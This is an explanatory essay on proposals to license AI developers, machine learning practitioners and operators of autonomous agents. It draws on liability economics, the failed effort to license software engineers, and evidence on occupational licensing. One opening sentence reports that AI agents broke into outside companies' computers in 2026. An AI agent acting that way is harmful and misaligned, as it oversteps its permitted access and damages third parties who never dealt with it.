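# Proposals to license AI developers and the operators of autonomous agents

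## What a license is and what it can do for third parties

Proposals to license AI developers would make it unlawful to build, release or run certain AI systems without permission that a government can revoke. In the 1990s, American engineers were already arguing over whether the professional engineer's license should extend to people who write software. Later proposals covered individual machine learning practitioners, and then frontier developers, the companies that train frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time). The newest proposals concern agents, AI systems that take actions such as running code or making purchases with little step-by-step direction. They would impose duties on the operator, the person or company that puts an agent to work and gives it access to tools and accounts. Bills of this kind reached the US Congress after agents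 broke into outside companies' computers in 2026.

Much of the argument concerns third parties, people who never agreed to deal with an AI system but whom it can harm. They are not its developer, operator or user. For example, a shopkeeper is a third party if an agent running an errand for a stranger deletes the shop's customer records.

### Licenses and their neighbors

A license, or permit, is legal permission to do something that is unlawful without it. The issuer can suspend or revoke it. An American doctor, for example, breaks the law by practicing without a state license, and in 1889 the US Supreme Court upheld West Virginia's power to require one. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022), a guide for state officials, ranks licensing as the most restrictive way to regulate an occupation because it reserves both the job title and the work for license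 holders.

The guide also reproduces Nebraska's test for when licensing is appropriate. The work must be able to cause serious harm, its practitioners must be hard to supervise, a statute must be able to clearly distinguish it from other work, and it must not consist mainly of things that ordinary people do anyway. Software has always fit the last two conditions poorly, since anyone with a laptop can write it. Many AI proposals therefore set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which a rule applies.

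Certification is weaker than a license. A certifying body states that a person or product meets a standard, but those without certification may still practice or sell. The American Association of Medical Assistants certifies medical assistants, for example, but employers may hire assistants who lack its certificate. The National Governors Association warns that the names can mislead. A "certified nurse aide" in the United States generally cannot work in a nursing facility without the credential, so the certificate is really a license.

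Registration means entry on an official list. In many places, building contractors give the state their name, address and line of work before they start, and nobody examines them. A register is useful for AI because it makes a person, a model or an agent traceable.

Pre-release approval applies to the product. A developer may not release a model until an authority has cleared it, much as a drug company may not sell a new medicine until a regulator has approved it. Even a developer with a spotless record needs approval for each new model. Governments sometimes control releases this way without a statute that creates a license, a practice called de facto licensing.

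In another variant, the state licenses the auditor. A public accountant, for example, needs a license to sign off on a company's books, but the company doesn't need one to keep them. The AI equivalent is an independent verification organization, which checks a developer's safety practices and, in some proposals, is licensed by the government. If the organization does its job badly, the state can shut it down, though this may have little effect on the developer it was checking.

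### What any scheme has to settle

An individual engineer, the company that develops a model, or the operator of an agent could hold the license. An engineer can refuse to sign off on a dangerous system, but an employer can usually find another engineer. A company has more control over what it builds, and more legal resources. When an agent causes damage, the developer may have trained the model months earlier without knowing anything about the task, and the operator who chose the task may understand little about the model.

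Licensing schemes also differ in what conduct leads to revocation. In 1980, according to the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, Wolfson and colleagues distinguished between regulating inputs and regulating outputs. Regulating inputs keeps people out of an occupation until they qualify, while regulating outputs lets anyone in and forces out those whose work falls below a standard. Physician licensing regulates both. An AI scheme might revoke a license for a missing safeguard, for a concealed accident, or only for the accident itself. In the last case, the threat of revocation still deters, but the regulator steps in only after someone is hurt.

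A licensing scheme can offer third parties prevention of harm, notice, and monetary compensation. Notice means that the people affected learn of a danger or an injury and who is responsible for it. Proposals often fail to distinguish these three, but a scheme can provide any one without the others.

### Why contracts and lawsuits fall short

Contracts protect the people who sign them. Customers who understand that a product is risky will pay less for it, and *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) notes that this alone can give a firm the right incentive to make it safer. A pedestrian has no contract with a passing driver and so can't create this kind of incentive.

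The pedestrian can sue, and in theory lawsuits work very well. Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident given that spending, and *h* the harm an accident would do. The best level of care for society minimizes *x + p(x)h*. Under strict liability, where an injurer pays for any harm it causes, the firm bears that whole total and so chooses that level of care. The court needs to observe only the harm. Under the negligence rule, where an injurer pays only if it took less care than the court thinks proper, the outcome is the same as long as the court sets the standard correctly.

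Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, argues that whether liability or regulation works better in a given industry depends on who knows the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether anyone will sue, and what each system costs to run.

The party running a risk often understands it best, which is a reason to rely on lawsuits rather than regulation. A safety agency does not know, for example, whether a particular backyard tree will hit the neighbor's garage. But an agency may know more than a firm about technical hazards that take specialist medical or ecological knowledge to judge. AI does not fit neatly into either category, because a developer sees its own training runs and test results first but may still not know the chance of a catastrophe.

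Inability to pay is the factor that matters most for very large harms. Lawyers call an injurer judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full what it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm, and who will treat that prospect exactly like the prospect of causing $30,000 of harm. Insurance does not fix this by itself, because this person has a good reason not to buy full cover: seven-tenths of the premium would go toward losses they would never have had to bear.

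An injurer who has the money to pay damages may still escape liability because nobody sues. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, call this the disappearing defendant problem and distinguish it from the judgment-proof problem, in which the injurer cannot pay. The disappearing defendant problem arises when harm is hard to trace, slow to appear, or spread so thinly that no single victim finds it worthwhile to sue. An agent acting through a borrowed account is a clear case of harm that is hard to trace. A register of agents would help victims identify the injurer, but it would not help them collect from one who cannot pay.

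Administrative cost is a reason to favor lawsuits over regulation. Shavell (2012) finds an intrinsic saving in lawsuits because courts examine a firm's conduct only after harm has happened, whereas regulators ordinarily check compliance whether or not it has. The expense of litigation reduces that saving. By several estimates that Shavell cites, the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

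### A worked example

Suppose a firm with $2 billion in assets runs a 1% risk of causing $50 billion of harm to outsiders. A $100 million precaution would halve the risk. Expected harm is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, and expected liability is the part of that expected harm the firm would pay.

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the precaution | $0 | $100 million |
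| Expected harm | $500 million | $250 million |
| Total for society | $500 million | $350 million |
| Firm's expected liability | $20 million | $10 million |
| Total for the firm | $20 million | $110 million |

The precaution costs $100 million and reduces expected harm to society by $250 million. The firm can lose no more than its $2 billion in assets, however large the disaster, so the precaution reduces its expected liability by only $10 million. The firm therefore skips the precaution, and would need $20 billion in assets for it to pay for itself.

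These figures make lawsuits look more effective than they are, because they assume that victims always sue and win. If victims do so only half the time, the firm's saving drops to $5 million. A negligence rule raises the saving, since a firm that takes proper care then owes nothing, but only to $20 million, a fifth of the cost.

If a regulator makes the precaution a condition of the firm's license, the firm's only lawful options are to spend the $100 million or stay out of the business. It will spend the money if it expects the activity to bring in more than $110 million, the cost of the precaution plus the $10 million in liability that remains.

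That corrects the firm's level of care, but the firm may still carry on an activity whose costs to society exceed its benefits. The activity is worth having only if its benefits exceed $350 million, because $250 million of expected harm remains on top of the cost of the precaution. If the total benefit is $200 million and the firm collects all of it, the firm will get its license, obey every condition, and leave society $150 million worse off on average. Shavell makes the general point that a firm under safety regulation has to follow the rules but does not have to pay for the expected harm its activity still causes.

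The regulator also has to know that the precaution exists, what it costs and how well it works, and be able to check that the firm has taken it. It needs a reasonable estimate of the original risk too. With $50 billion at stake, halving the risk is worth $100 million only if the risk was at least 0.4% to begin with. At 0.3%, the $100 million precaution would prevent only $75 million of expected harm. For a kind of disaster that has never happened, there is no accident record from which to tell 0.3% from 1%, and this seems to me the weakest point in the argument for licensing.

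Firms also differ in how much harm they would cause. In a numerical example in Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, the harm each party would cause ranges from $10,000 to $100,000, and the regulator cannot tell the parties apart. The best single standard requires each to spend $86.12 on care, which is too much for the safer half and too little for the more dangerous half. If the parties have $80,000 in assets and face a 90% chance of suit, lawsuits alone do better than that standard, and a lower standard of $70 combined with lawsuits does better still. If they have $60,000 and face a 50% chance of suit, the full $86.12 standard is best, and lawsuits do not lead anyone to take more care. The firm in the worked example could pay for only 4% of the harm it might do, so regulation would have to provide nearly all of its incentive to take care.

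Compulsory insurance is a possible license condition that requires less of the regulator. At a fair price, full cover would cost the firm $500 million without the precaution and $250 million with it. The firm would take the precaution to save on premiums, and would enter the business only if it expected to earn more than $350 million. The insurance would also compensate victims. But the insurer must be able to check whether the precaution is in place. If it cannot, Shavell shows, a fully insured firm may take even less care than an uninsured one that stands to lose its assets. Someone must also be willing to sell $50 billion of cover. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025), which examines frontier AI, brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI perils seen so far, but that expectation does not extend to catastrophic risks.

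### Revocation and fines

A regulator that catches the firm without its precaution can fine it or revoke its license before anyone is hurt. If the firm secretly skips the precaution, it keeps the $100 million and takes on $10 million of extra expected liability, for a net gain of $90 million. If inspectors catch one such omission in ten, any fine above $900 million will deter it. If they catch one in fifty, the fine would have to exceed $4.5 billion, but the firm can pay at most $2 billion. The expected fine would then be only $40 million, so the firm's limited assets weaken fines as a deterrent, as they do damages.

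Revoking a license takes away future earnings, including some that would survive bankruptcy. The owners and engineers of a bankrupt company can raise new money and start again under another name, but they cannot do so lawfully if the regulator refuses them a new license. If those later earnings are worth $5 billion to them, a one-in-fifty chance of losing them is an expected loss of $100 million, which exceeds the $90 million gain. The threat is much weaker where people can move to work that pays as well and needs no license, or to a country that does not require one.

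Revocation also stops the firm from doing the same thing again, whereas a company that has paid a fine can turn the same system back on. Economists call this effect of revocation incapacitation, and Polinsky and Shavell (2008) list it separately from fines in *Law, Public Enforcement of*. Incapacitation is incomplete for AI, because revoking a developer's license does not recall copies of a model that other people have already downloaded.

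Neither fines nor revocation compensates victims, since fines usually go to the state and revocation raises no money. Revocation can even leave victims worse off, because the company loses income it might have used to pay them. A license helps compensate third parties only if the issuer attaches a condition for that purpose, such as compulsory insurance or a minimum level of assets. An asset requirement is cruder than compulsory insurance because it shuts out small firms that could cover the expected cost of their activity but not the worst case.

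## The attempt to license software engineers, 1993 to 2019

The professional engineer's license is the nearest American precedent for licensing the individuals who build AI systems. Every state issues one, and it gives a named person a duty to the public. That person can lose the right to practice for neglecting it. Between 1993 and 2019, computing societies, state boards and universities argued over whether people who write safety-critical software, such as the code in medical devices and aircraft, should hold this license, but very few of them ever did.

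### How an engineer's license works

States write their own engineering laws, but the requirements are similar. A candidate needs a four-year degree from an accredited engineering program and must pass an eight-hour examination on the fundamentals of engineering, usually in the last year of college. The candidate must then complete four years of supervised work and pass a second examination on principles and practice. *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* (Knight and Leveson, 2002) also lists written recommendations from other licensed engineers, which are part of the model law that the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) urges state legislatures to adopt.

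Licensed engineers stamp their seal on plans they have prepared or supervised. By doing so, they take responsibility for the plans' accuracy and completeness, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review* (2018). Where a road or building design needs state approval, only the engineer who authorizes the documents must hold a license, however many people worked on them. An employer who wants a dangerous design approved must therefore find a license holder willing to risk their career by authorizing it, so an engineer's refusal has more force than an ordinary employee's.

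A state can fine engineers or revoke their licenses for practicing beyond their competence. But most states' licenses don't name a specialty, so engineers decide for themselves which jobs they are competent to do. The state usually learns of a misjudgment after the fact.

Under NSPE's code of ethics, engineers' first duty is to the public. They must act as "faithful agents or trustees" for their employers, but they must "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public." If an employer overrules an engineer's judgment in a way that endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the employer and any other appropriate authority. If the employer insists on plans that violate engineering standards, the engineer must notify the authorities and withdraw from the project. Engineers must also keep their employers' secrets unless the law or the code requires disclosure.

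NSPE is a voluntary society and cannot revoke anyone's license. The enforceable duties come from state laws and the conduct rules of state boards. The duty also does not protect an engineer who obeys it. In one ethics case that NSPE published, an engineer rejected a shipment on safety grounds, and a supervisor overruled the decision despite also being a licensed engineer. The engineer went to senior management, was fired for insubordination, and then reported the danger to a federal agency.

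### The industry exemption

Most American engineers never acquire these duties, because they work for companies and don't need a license. Knight and Leveson found that nearly every state lets company employees practice without one. They report that in 2001 about 40% of civil engineers held a license, the highest share of any branch, compared with 10% of electrical engineers. One in five engineers across all branches held a license, according to an undated article in the trade magazine Building Design+Construction.

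The usual argument for the exemption is that a manufacturer is responsible for its products and can judge its own engineers better than a homeowner can judge a contractor. This protects the manufacturer from incompetent staff but does much less for people its products can injure. NSPE's *Licensure Exemptions* (2023) calls for states to abolish the exemptions because unlicensed engineers do not have the same legal and ethical obligations as licensed ones. NSPE wants someone involved in the decisions whose duty to safety overrides everything else. It also represents license holders, who would gain work if states abolished the exemptions.

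A gas disaster in Massachusetts tested the exemption. On September 13, 2018, a crew working for the utility Columbia Gas disconnected an old cast-iron gas main in the Merrimack Valley. The network's pressure regulators still relied on sensing lines attached to that main. As pressure in the disconnected main fell, the regulators opened fully and sent high-pressure gas into a system built for about half a pound per square inch. Fires and explosions damaged 131 buildings, killed one person and sent 22 to the hospital, including three firefighters, according to NTSB's *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019). Underground Infrastructure's *Feds Recommend New Requirements After Natural Gas Disaster* (2019) reports that thousands of homes and businesses lost heat and hot water, some for months. Many of the victims were the utility's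 customers but had no say in who designed its pipe replacements, and the firefighters were entirely third parties.

The field engineer who drew up the plans had no license, and Massachusetts law did not require one for utility work. He told investigators he had not looked at the drawings showing the sensing lines. In its 2018 report, the NTSB judged that a review by every department, together with a licensed engineer's seal, would probably have caught the omission. Its findings a year later were more cautious, giving the probable cause as weak engineering management and saying only that a seal would show that a qualified professional had approved the plans. A licensed engineer working from the same incomplete package might also have missed the lines, but requiring a seal would have given someone the duty and the standing to ask for the missing drawings.

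Massachusetts followed the NTSB's recommendation to end its exemption for utilities, and the NTSB then asked 31 other states to require a licensed engineer's approval for gas projects. Their governors received letters requesting an update within 90 days, according to NSPE (2020). NSPE counted 53 states and territories that still allowed exemptions of some kind, 16 of which exempted public utilities. That is far fewer than the NTSB's 31, perhaps because some states let gas projects go without an engineer's seal under broader exemptions.

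### Texas and the computing societies

Two organizations led the effort to make software engineering a profession: the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists, and the Computer Society of IEEE, the much larger institute of electrical and electronics engineers. In 1993 they set up a joint committee, which later sponsored a code of ethics, a model curriculum and a "body of knowledge" listing what a software engineer should know. Licensing was not the declared goal, and many members opposed it.

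Texas had reserved the professional title "engineer" for license holders since 1937, but software companies were giving titles such as "certified system engineer" to people who had passed a company test. In June 1998, the Texas Board of Professional Engineers recognized software engineering as a branch in which it would grant licenses. It asked the two societies to help define what an examination should cover, and at first they agreed.

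ACM appointed an advisory panel in March 1999. The Texas board's representatives told the panel that they wanted to license software engineers to assure public safety. According to *Not Now, Not Like This*, an account of the decision in ACM's magazine, the panel agreed that no form of licensing then available could do that. Software had no equivalent of a building code, and engineers had no good vocabulary for discussing whether a program's design was structurally sound. In addition, the Texas rules covered independent consultants but not employees of the companies that made safety-critical systems.

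In May 1999, ACM's governing Council declared licensing premature and ineffective as a remedy for unreliable software. It withdrew from the Texas examination work and asked the board to take ACM's name off its website. The panel had been divided. Some members thought licensing was inevitable and wanted ACM to help make it sensible, and some hoped that starting the process would push the field to mature. The majority feared that ACM's help would mislead the public into believing that someone knew how to guarantee safe software. Several Council members also suspected that organizations funded by license fees saw programmers as a growth market. Critics of AI licensing later suspected large firms of similar self-interest.

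ACM stayed on the joint committee for another year. It left in June 2000, when the Council concluded that the committee had become too closely tied to promoting the engineer's license.

The Council's argument about public safety set a very high standard for licensing. No license guarantees safe work, as medical licenses show, but a license could be worthwhile if it only made dangerous mistakes less common. NSPE likewise supports licensing engineers without expecting it to prevent all harm. ACM's complaint about coverage is harder to answer, because the quality of the examination hardly matters if the people who write the dangerous code don't need a license.

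Knight and Leveson, who led an ACM task force on safety-critical software, developed that complaint. Individuals rarely sell such software directly to the public, so almost everyone who writes it would fall under the industry exemption. If the exemption were removed, it would be unclear which of the requirements writers, designers, coders, testers and managers who work on a large system should need a license. The task force also asked whether someone who builds a spreadsheet is practicing software engineering. This is one of the ways software fits Nebraska's test for licensing poorly.

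The examination suited software badly. The fundamentals paper covered thermodynamics, fluid mechanics and the strength of materials, which took time away from computer science. Lawsuits by failed candidates had led examiners to use only multiple-choice questions, which are a poor test of whether someone can design a safe control system. Examiners revised a paper about every three years, too slowly for computing, and in most states a license lasted for life. The pass mark could also require only minimal competence, because no state would exclude large numbers of people from an occupation that was short of workers.

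One of the task force's objections was that licensing would probably expose software engineers to malpractice claims, which American courts had refused to hear because software engineering was not a licensed profession. Knight and Leveson worried about insurance premiums, which in some professions reached $50,000 a year, and about juries deciding what counts as good engineering. But licensing would also give people injured by faulty software another defendant to sue, probably an insured one. Malpractice suits could have supplied some of the compensation that revoking a license does not.

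The task force unanimously rejected licensing engineers for safety-critical software, but it wanted alternatives considered, including government oversight, pressure from insurers, and independent inspection of the software. Inspection has an advantage over examining the engineer because it directly checks the software that could cause harm.

Supporters of licensing pointed out that states and provinces began to regulate engineers after boilers exploded and bridges collapsed. In many software failures, they argued, the programmers had ignored simple, well-known principles of design, which a license would at least have required them to learn. Opponents replied that nobody had agreed on which principles belonged in the examination. The committee writing the body of knowledge had expressly left out the special techniques of safety-critical software, even though such software was the justification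 for licensing.

The change mattered little in Texas. The board let applicants with at least 12 or 16 years of experience, depending on their degree, skip the examinations, although it scrutinized them more closely and required more endorsements. By May 2002 the state had 44 licensed software engineers. Kennedy and Vardi, two computer scientists who had opposed licensing from the start, reviewed the first four years in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* (2002) and found "practically no effect, either positive or negative." No student had asked them about a license, and their former students in the software industry had never encountered one, though Rice did rename its software engineering course "software construction." Their review relies on their own observations and doesn't measure software failures, but so few licenses could hardly have changed the safety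 of software across Texas.

### The examination nobody took

Licensing without an exam could not spread far beyond Texas, because most states had no equivalent of its waiver. C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering* reports that the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which writes the licensing exams that states use, approved work on a software engineering exam after ten state boards sent letters of support. The IEEE Computer Society, IEEE-USA, NSPE and the Texas board developed the exam, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). Twelve people took it when it was first offered in April 2013, and six passed.

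Attendance stayed low. NCEES counted 81 candidates in the first five sittings, or about 16 a year in a country with more than a million software developers. Only 19 registered for April 2018. NCEES policy requires a review when an examination has fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. The committee that conducted the review in January 2018 saw too little prospect of growth and recommended ending the examination. The board agreed the next month, and the last sitting was in April 2019.

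IEEE-USA InSight, a publication of IEEE's American branch, attributes part of the shortage to the fundamentals examination, which candidates had to pass first. Many competent software engineers had the wrong background for it, and those who could pass it could instead take the computer engineering examination, which already covered software design. The industry exemption is a simpler explanation, because people had little reason to prepare for two examinations and document four years of experience for a license that neither their employers nor the law required.

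The episode is therefore weak evidence about what a compulsory software license would do. For most people who wrote dangerous software, the engineer's license worked like a voluntary certificate, and too few people wanted it. Supporters of certifying machine learning practitioners later faced the same problem. A compulsory license would have to end the industry exemption for at least some software and specify which, and no American state tried this.

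Canada went further in granting licenses. Provincial engineering bodies there control the title "engineer," and when Memorial University of Newfoundland opened a software engineering program outside its engineering faculty, the regulators sued over the name and the dispute went to mediation. In 2001 the national accreditation board approved software engineering programs at three universities, and by late 2002 Ontario had licensed about 300 engineers who specialized in software. Most of them had trained in a related branch such as electrical engineering, and few had studied computer science. The provinces had still not settled when a licensed engineer must control a software project, as one must for a bridge, so licensing gave the public little assurance that an engineer had checked the code.

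### What licensing has done in other occupations

Hardly anyone held a software license, so evidence on whether licensing protects people has to come from other occupations. The most useful studies are natural experiments, in which states or cities change their licensing rules at different times and researchers compare places that have changed their rules with places that have not yet.

The best evidence that licensing has a benefit comes from midwifery. Between 1900 and 1940, many American states and municipalities began to require midwives to have licenses. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compared the change in maternal deaths after each law with the change in places where the rules stayed the same. Requiring a license reduced maternal mortality by roughly 7%. In 1915 about 600 American women died for every 100,000 live births, so a 7%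 reduction would have prevented about 42 of those deaths. The laws also seem to have reduced deaths among nonwhite infants, though this result is less certain.

Studies of modern services are less encouraging. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) used data from a large website where homeowners hire people such as plumbers and painters. The site displayed each professional's license after verifying it. Because this happened at different times for different people, the researchers could test whether customers responded to the license. Customers barely responded, and prices and review ratings mattered far more to them. The study also compared states and occupations with stricter and looser licensing rules. Stricter rules went with less competition and higher prices, but customers left no better ratings and were no more likely to use the site again.

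Studies of health care found similar results. States differ in how much they let nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training, do without a doctor's supervision. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) found that tighter limits raised the price of a routine child checkup by 3% to 16%, with no detectable effect on infant mortality or malpractice premiums. *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (Kleiner and Kudrle, 2000) examined the teeth of new Air Force recruits who had grown up under different states' dental licensing rules. Recruits from the stricter states had no healthier teeth, though dental work cost more there.

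These findings conflict less than they seem to. The midwifery laws introduced a license where there had been none, when some midwives had no training and patients had little way to tell who did. The modern studies mostly compare strict licensing with looser licensing, in markets where customers can also read reviews or rely on a clinic's reputation. A first, basic requirement may save lives even if later additions only raise prices. AI licensing would be a first requirement. But the early midwifery boards knew some things that made childbirth safer, such as clean hands, and ACM objected in 1999 that software examiners had no equivalent knowledge.

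Nearly all of this evidence concerns customers. The mothers, homeowners and dental patients received the service themselves, and the closest any of these studies comes to a third party is an infant. A customer's review of an electrician would probably not record a fire that started two years later and spread to the house next door. Higher prices hurt customers, but if they lead people to buy less of a service that endangers the neighbors, the neighbors are safer. A costly license is therefore a crude way to reduce the excess activity that Shavell identified.

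Accounting is a closer comparison for effects on outsiders, because investors rely on auditors they did not hire. American states raised the education requirement for certified public accountants to 150 credit hours at different times. Barrios (2022), in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, found that the rule reduced the number of people entering the profession, both strong and weak candidates, and that accountants who qualified under it did no better on measures such as how long they stayed in public accounting. He measured accountants' careers rather than investors' losses. These studies provide almost no evidence on whether licensing the person who does the work makes bystanders safer.

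## Proposals to certify or license machine learning practitioners, 2018 to 2026

Machine learning practitioners design models, gather their training data, and train and test them. American law does not require a license for this work, and the first rules for it were voluntary. By 2019, companies, governments and other groups had published at least 84 statements of principles for ethical AI, such as fairness and respect for human dignity. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) argued that these statements would achieve little without a way to enforce them.

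Many of the statements resembled the four classic principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, thought those principles worked in medicine because of conditions that AI lacked. Doctors share the aim of improving their patients' health and have a fiduciary duty to put their patients' interests first, while AI companies owe that duty to their shareholders. Medicine also has detailed norms, which doctors have revised after scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, and ethics committees with long experience of applying broad principles to particular cases. A doctor who breaks the rules can lose their license, whereas someone expelled from ACM or IEEE can carry on working as before.

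Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk AI. He found it odd that governments license professionals such as doctors but not the people who build systems to replace a professional's judgment. Licensing could start with public-sector and high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police. He did not describe an examination, a disciplinary board or a list of offenses, and he doubted that governments would act soon.

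### Testing a code of ethics

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether a code of ethics without penalties affects developers' choices. The researchers asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer and choose what they would do in 11 scenarios. Most scenarios came from dilemmas that programmers had posted online, on subjects such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers. The researchers told 29 of the students and 49 of the professionals that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, and showed them a short version of it. They told the other 34 students and 56 professionals only that the company had strong ethical standards.

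The code had no statistically significant effect on the answers to any scenario, for students or professionals. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars reduced their emissions only when their software detected an inspection. In that scenario, 42 of the 105 professionals chose to write software that would evade a test. They included 21 of the 49 who had seen the code and 21 of the 56 who had not.

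The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. In one scenario about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals with the code chose a particular action, compared with 50% of those without it, but even this gap was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing 11 scenarios. Both groups had been told that the company valued ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general reminder.

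Participants faced no penalty for ignoring the code and no pressure from a manager to ignore it. The result is evidence against relying on a published code alone, but it provides little evidence about a code backed by the threat of losing a license. Mittelstadt cites a review which found that codes affected behavior only when organizations enforced them and made them part of their culture. That finding supports penalties, though an outside licensing board may have less influence on a company's culture than its managers do.

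In the Volkswagen scenario, none of the 19 students who mentioned the real scandal chose to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students who follow such news may be more cautious anyway. But if knowing about the scandal made the difference, a licensing board might influence developers more by publicizing its disciplinary cases than by publishing its code of ethics.

### Malpractice without a license

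Courts could hold AI builders to a professional standard even if no government licensed them. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury can decide that a whole industry's usual practice is careless, but in a malpractice case it can decide only whether the defendant departed from the customs of the profession. Expert witnesses usually have to establish those customs, which can include the methods of a respected minority. Professionals also can't escape malpractice liability by contract.

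In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) argues that courts should defer to an occupation in this way only under three conditions. The work must depend on judgment because its science is uncertain, even competent practitioners must be unable to avoid bad outcomes, and society must need the service despite those outcomes. Choi, a professor of law and computer science at Ohio State University, had argued earlier that conventional software developers meet all three conditions, but he found AI builders a harder case.

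The difficulty comes partly from how training works. Programmers write each line of conventional software to do a particular job. The builder of a neural network chooses its structure, learning algorithm and settings (hyperparameters), and prepares the data. The algorithm then adjusts the strength of the network's connections until the network reproduces patterns in the data. If the result is poor, the builder changes the settings or the data and trains it again. A court would therefore have fewer human decisions to examine than in a conventional software case, although practitioners make many of those decisions by trial and error.

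Choi had no doubt that AI would cause harm even in competent hands, but in 2024 he did not think society depended on it enough to justify special deference to its builders. He favored strict liability for now, which American law once applied to aircraft. As AI becomes essential, he would have courts switch to the malpractice standard where experts still disagree, and to ordinary negligence where they have agreed on good practice.

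Strict liability is better for an injured third party, who doesn't have to prove carelessness. According to a review of Choi's article in the online legal journal Jotwell, the malpractice standard would strengthen people inside the field who are pushing for better design, because courts would enforce the customs they helped to establish. But customs can also be lax, and a jury would still have to accept them. Under either rule, a builder who loses in court owes damages but can keep working.

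### A federal license for AI engineers

Sharma (2025) proposes a much fuller scheme than Mittelstadt's. Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, would require a federal license to build commercial AI products. Applicants would have to complete standardized training and prove their competence. She wants AI degrees to include safety, security and ethics, which few now require, but would leave the content of the entry test to a licensing board.

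The board would also decide which tasks count as AI engineering. Training a model would count, for example, but the board would have to decide whether collecting the data or testing the model did too. The board would include both engineers and members of the public, and at least half of the engineers would not be practicing. Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer for misconduct, such as failing to check training data for privacy violations. Penalties would range from extra training to fines, suspension and revocation.

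Sharma expects courts to refuse to apply a malpractice standard until a compulsory license exists. Choi replies that licensing is neither necessary nor sufficient for such a standard, since courts first applied malpractice law to doctors when medical training was still rudimentary. Sharma's prediction is the safer one, given how American courts have treated malpractice claims against unlicensed software engineers, though Choi may be right about the history.

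Sharma's scheme exempts academic research and open-source work because the people doing it are not offering a product to the public. This leaves a large gap. She describes how the founder of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, built its product from freely available code and published research. Under her scheme, he would have needed a license to build it for sale, but the people who wrote the code he used would not. A company testing an unreleased model might also claim the research exemption, even if the model could harm outsiders during the test.

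Sharma concedes that professions often protect themselves. State medical boards lack the staff to monitor doctors, and boards controlled by practitioners have kept newcomers out. She would fund the AI board properly and perhaps give enforcement to a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). But she argues that government lacks the expertise to regulate AI well and is vulnerable to industry influence. The FTC would have the same problem if it had to judge whether an engineer trained a model properly, unless it could rely on experts whom the industry did not employ.

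### Registers and certificates

The British Computer Society, now BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, wants the British government to require AI practitioners to join a professional register. A 2024 paper led by its ethics group recommended registration for everyone in a high-stakes AI role, according to the technology news site DIGIT. UKAuthority's *BCS advocates that unethical tech leaders should be struck off* reports that the society's manifesto for that year's general election called for people who behaved unethically to be removed from the register, as happens to doctors and solicitors.

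The manifesto followed the scandal over Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. The Post Office prosecuted many of its branch operators for fraud, and some went to prison, while senior officials knew the system had severe problems. BCS promised that once the public inquiry ended, it would revoke the chartered status of any member who had broken its code of conduct.

Chartered status is BCS's mark of professional standing. Its *Delivering on the AI Opportunities Action Plan* describes a planned AI version of it for people who can demonstrate advanced expertise in both IT and AI. The society's president, Alastair Revell, wanted the government to make chartered status a license to practice in key areas of computing. Without such a requirement, a member who loses chartered status can keep working without the title.

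BCS's *AI ethics and professional registrations in the UK report* draws on a YouGov survey of more than 2,000 UK adults. According to the Engineering Council, 82% thought IT professionals in high-impact AI roles should register and meet independent standards, and 75% said they would trust someone more if they were on a public register. The survey doesn't show that registered practitioners build safer systems. BCS would probably gain members from compulsory registration, as NSPE would from ending the industry exemption for engineers.

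IEEE sells individuals an AI ethics certificate called CertifAIEd, which lasts three years. According to IEEE, it is for people with at least a year's experience of using AI at work, and candidates study transparency, accountability, privacy and algorithmic bias before taking an exam. IEEE offers it to insurance underwriters, lawyers and human resources staff as well as developers, so it is not mainly a test of whether someone can train a model safely. People who want to assess AI systems for IEEE must pass a separate exam and submit evidence of their competence to a review panel.

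The schemes differ most in whether someone without the credential could still do the work.

| Scheme | Entry test | Who disciplines | What could cost the credential | Could others do the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal AI engineer's license | Standardized training and proof of competence | Licensing board, perhaps with the FTC | Breaking technical or ethical standards | Only research and open-source work |
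| Malpractice suits | None | Courts | No credential to lose, only damages to pay | Yes |
| Chartered status in Britain, if made compulsory | Proof of expertise in IT and AI | The chartered institute | Breaking its code of conduct | Not in the roles covered |
| CertifAIEd | Training and an exam | Nobody with power to stop the work | Expires after three years | Yes |

### What an examination could cover

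The ACM objected in 1999 that nobody knew what a software license should test, and that objection also applies to AI. Mittelstadt adds that AI developers come from many disciplines and build systems for very different purposes, which makes it hard to write one standard for all of them. Sharma replies that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work, and that a license can still prohibit the worst practices. Her model for a detailed standard is American psychiatry's diagnostic manual, which took thousands of experts six years to write.

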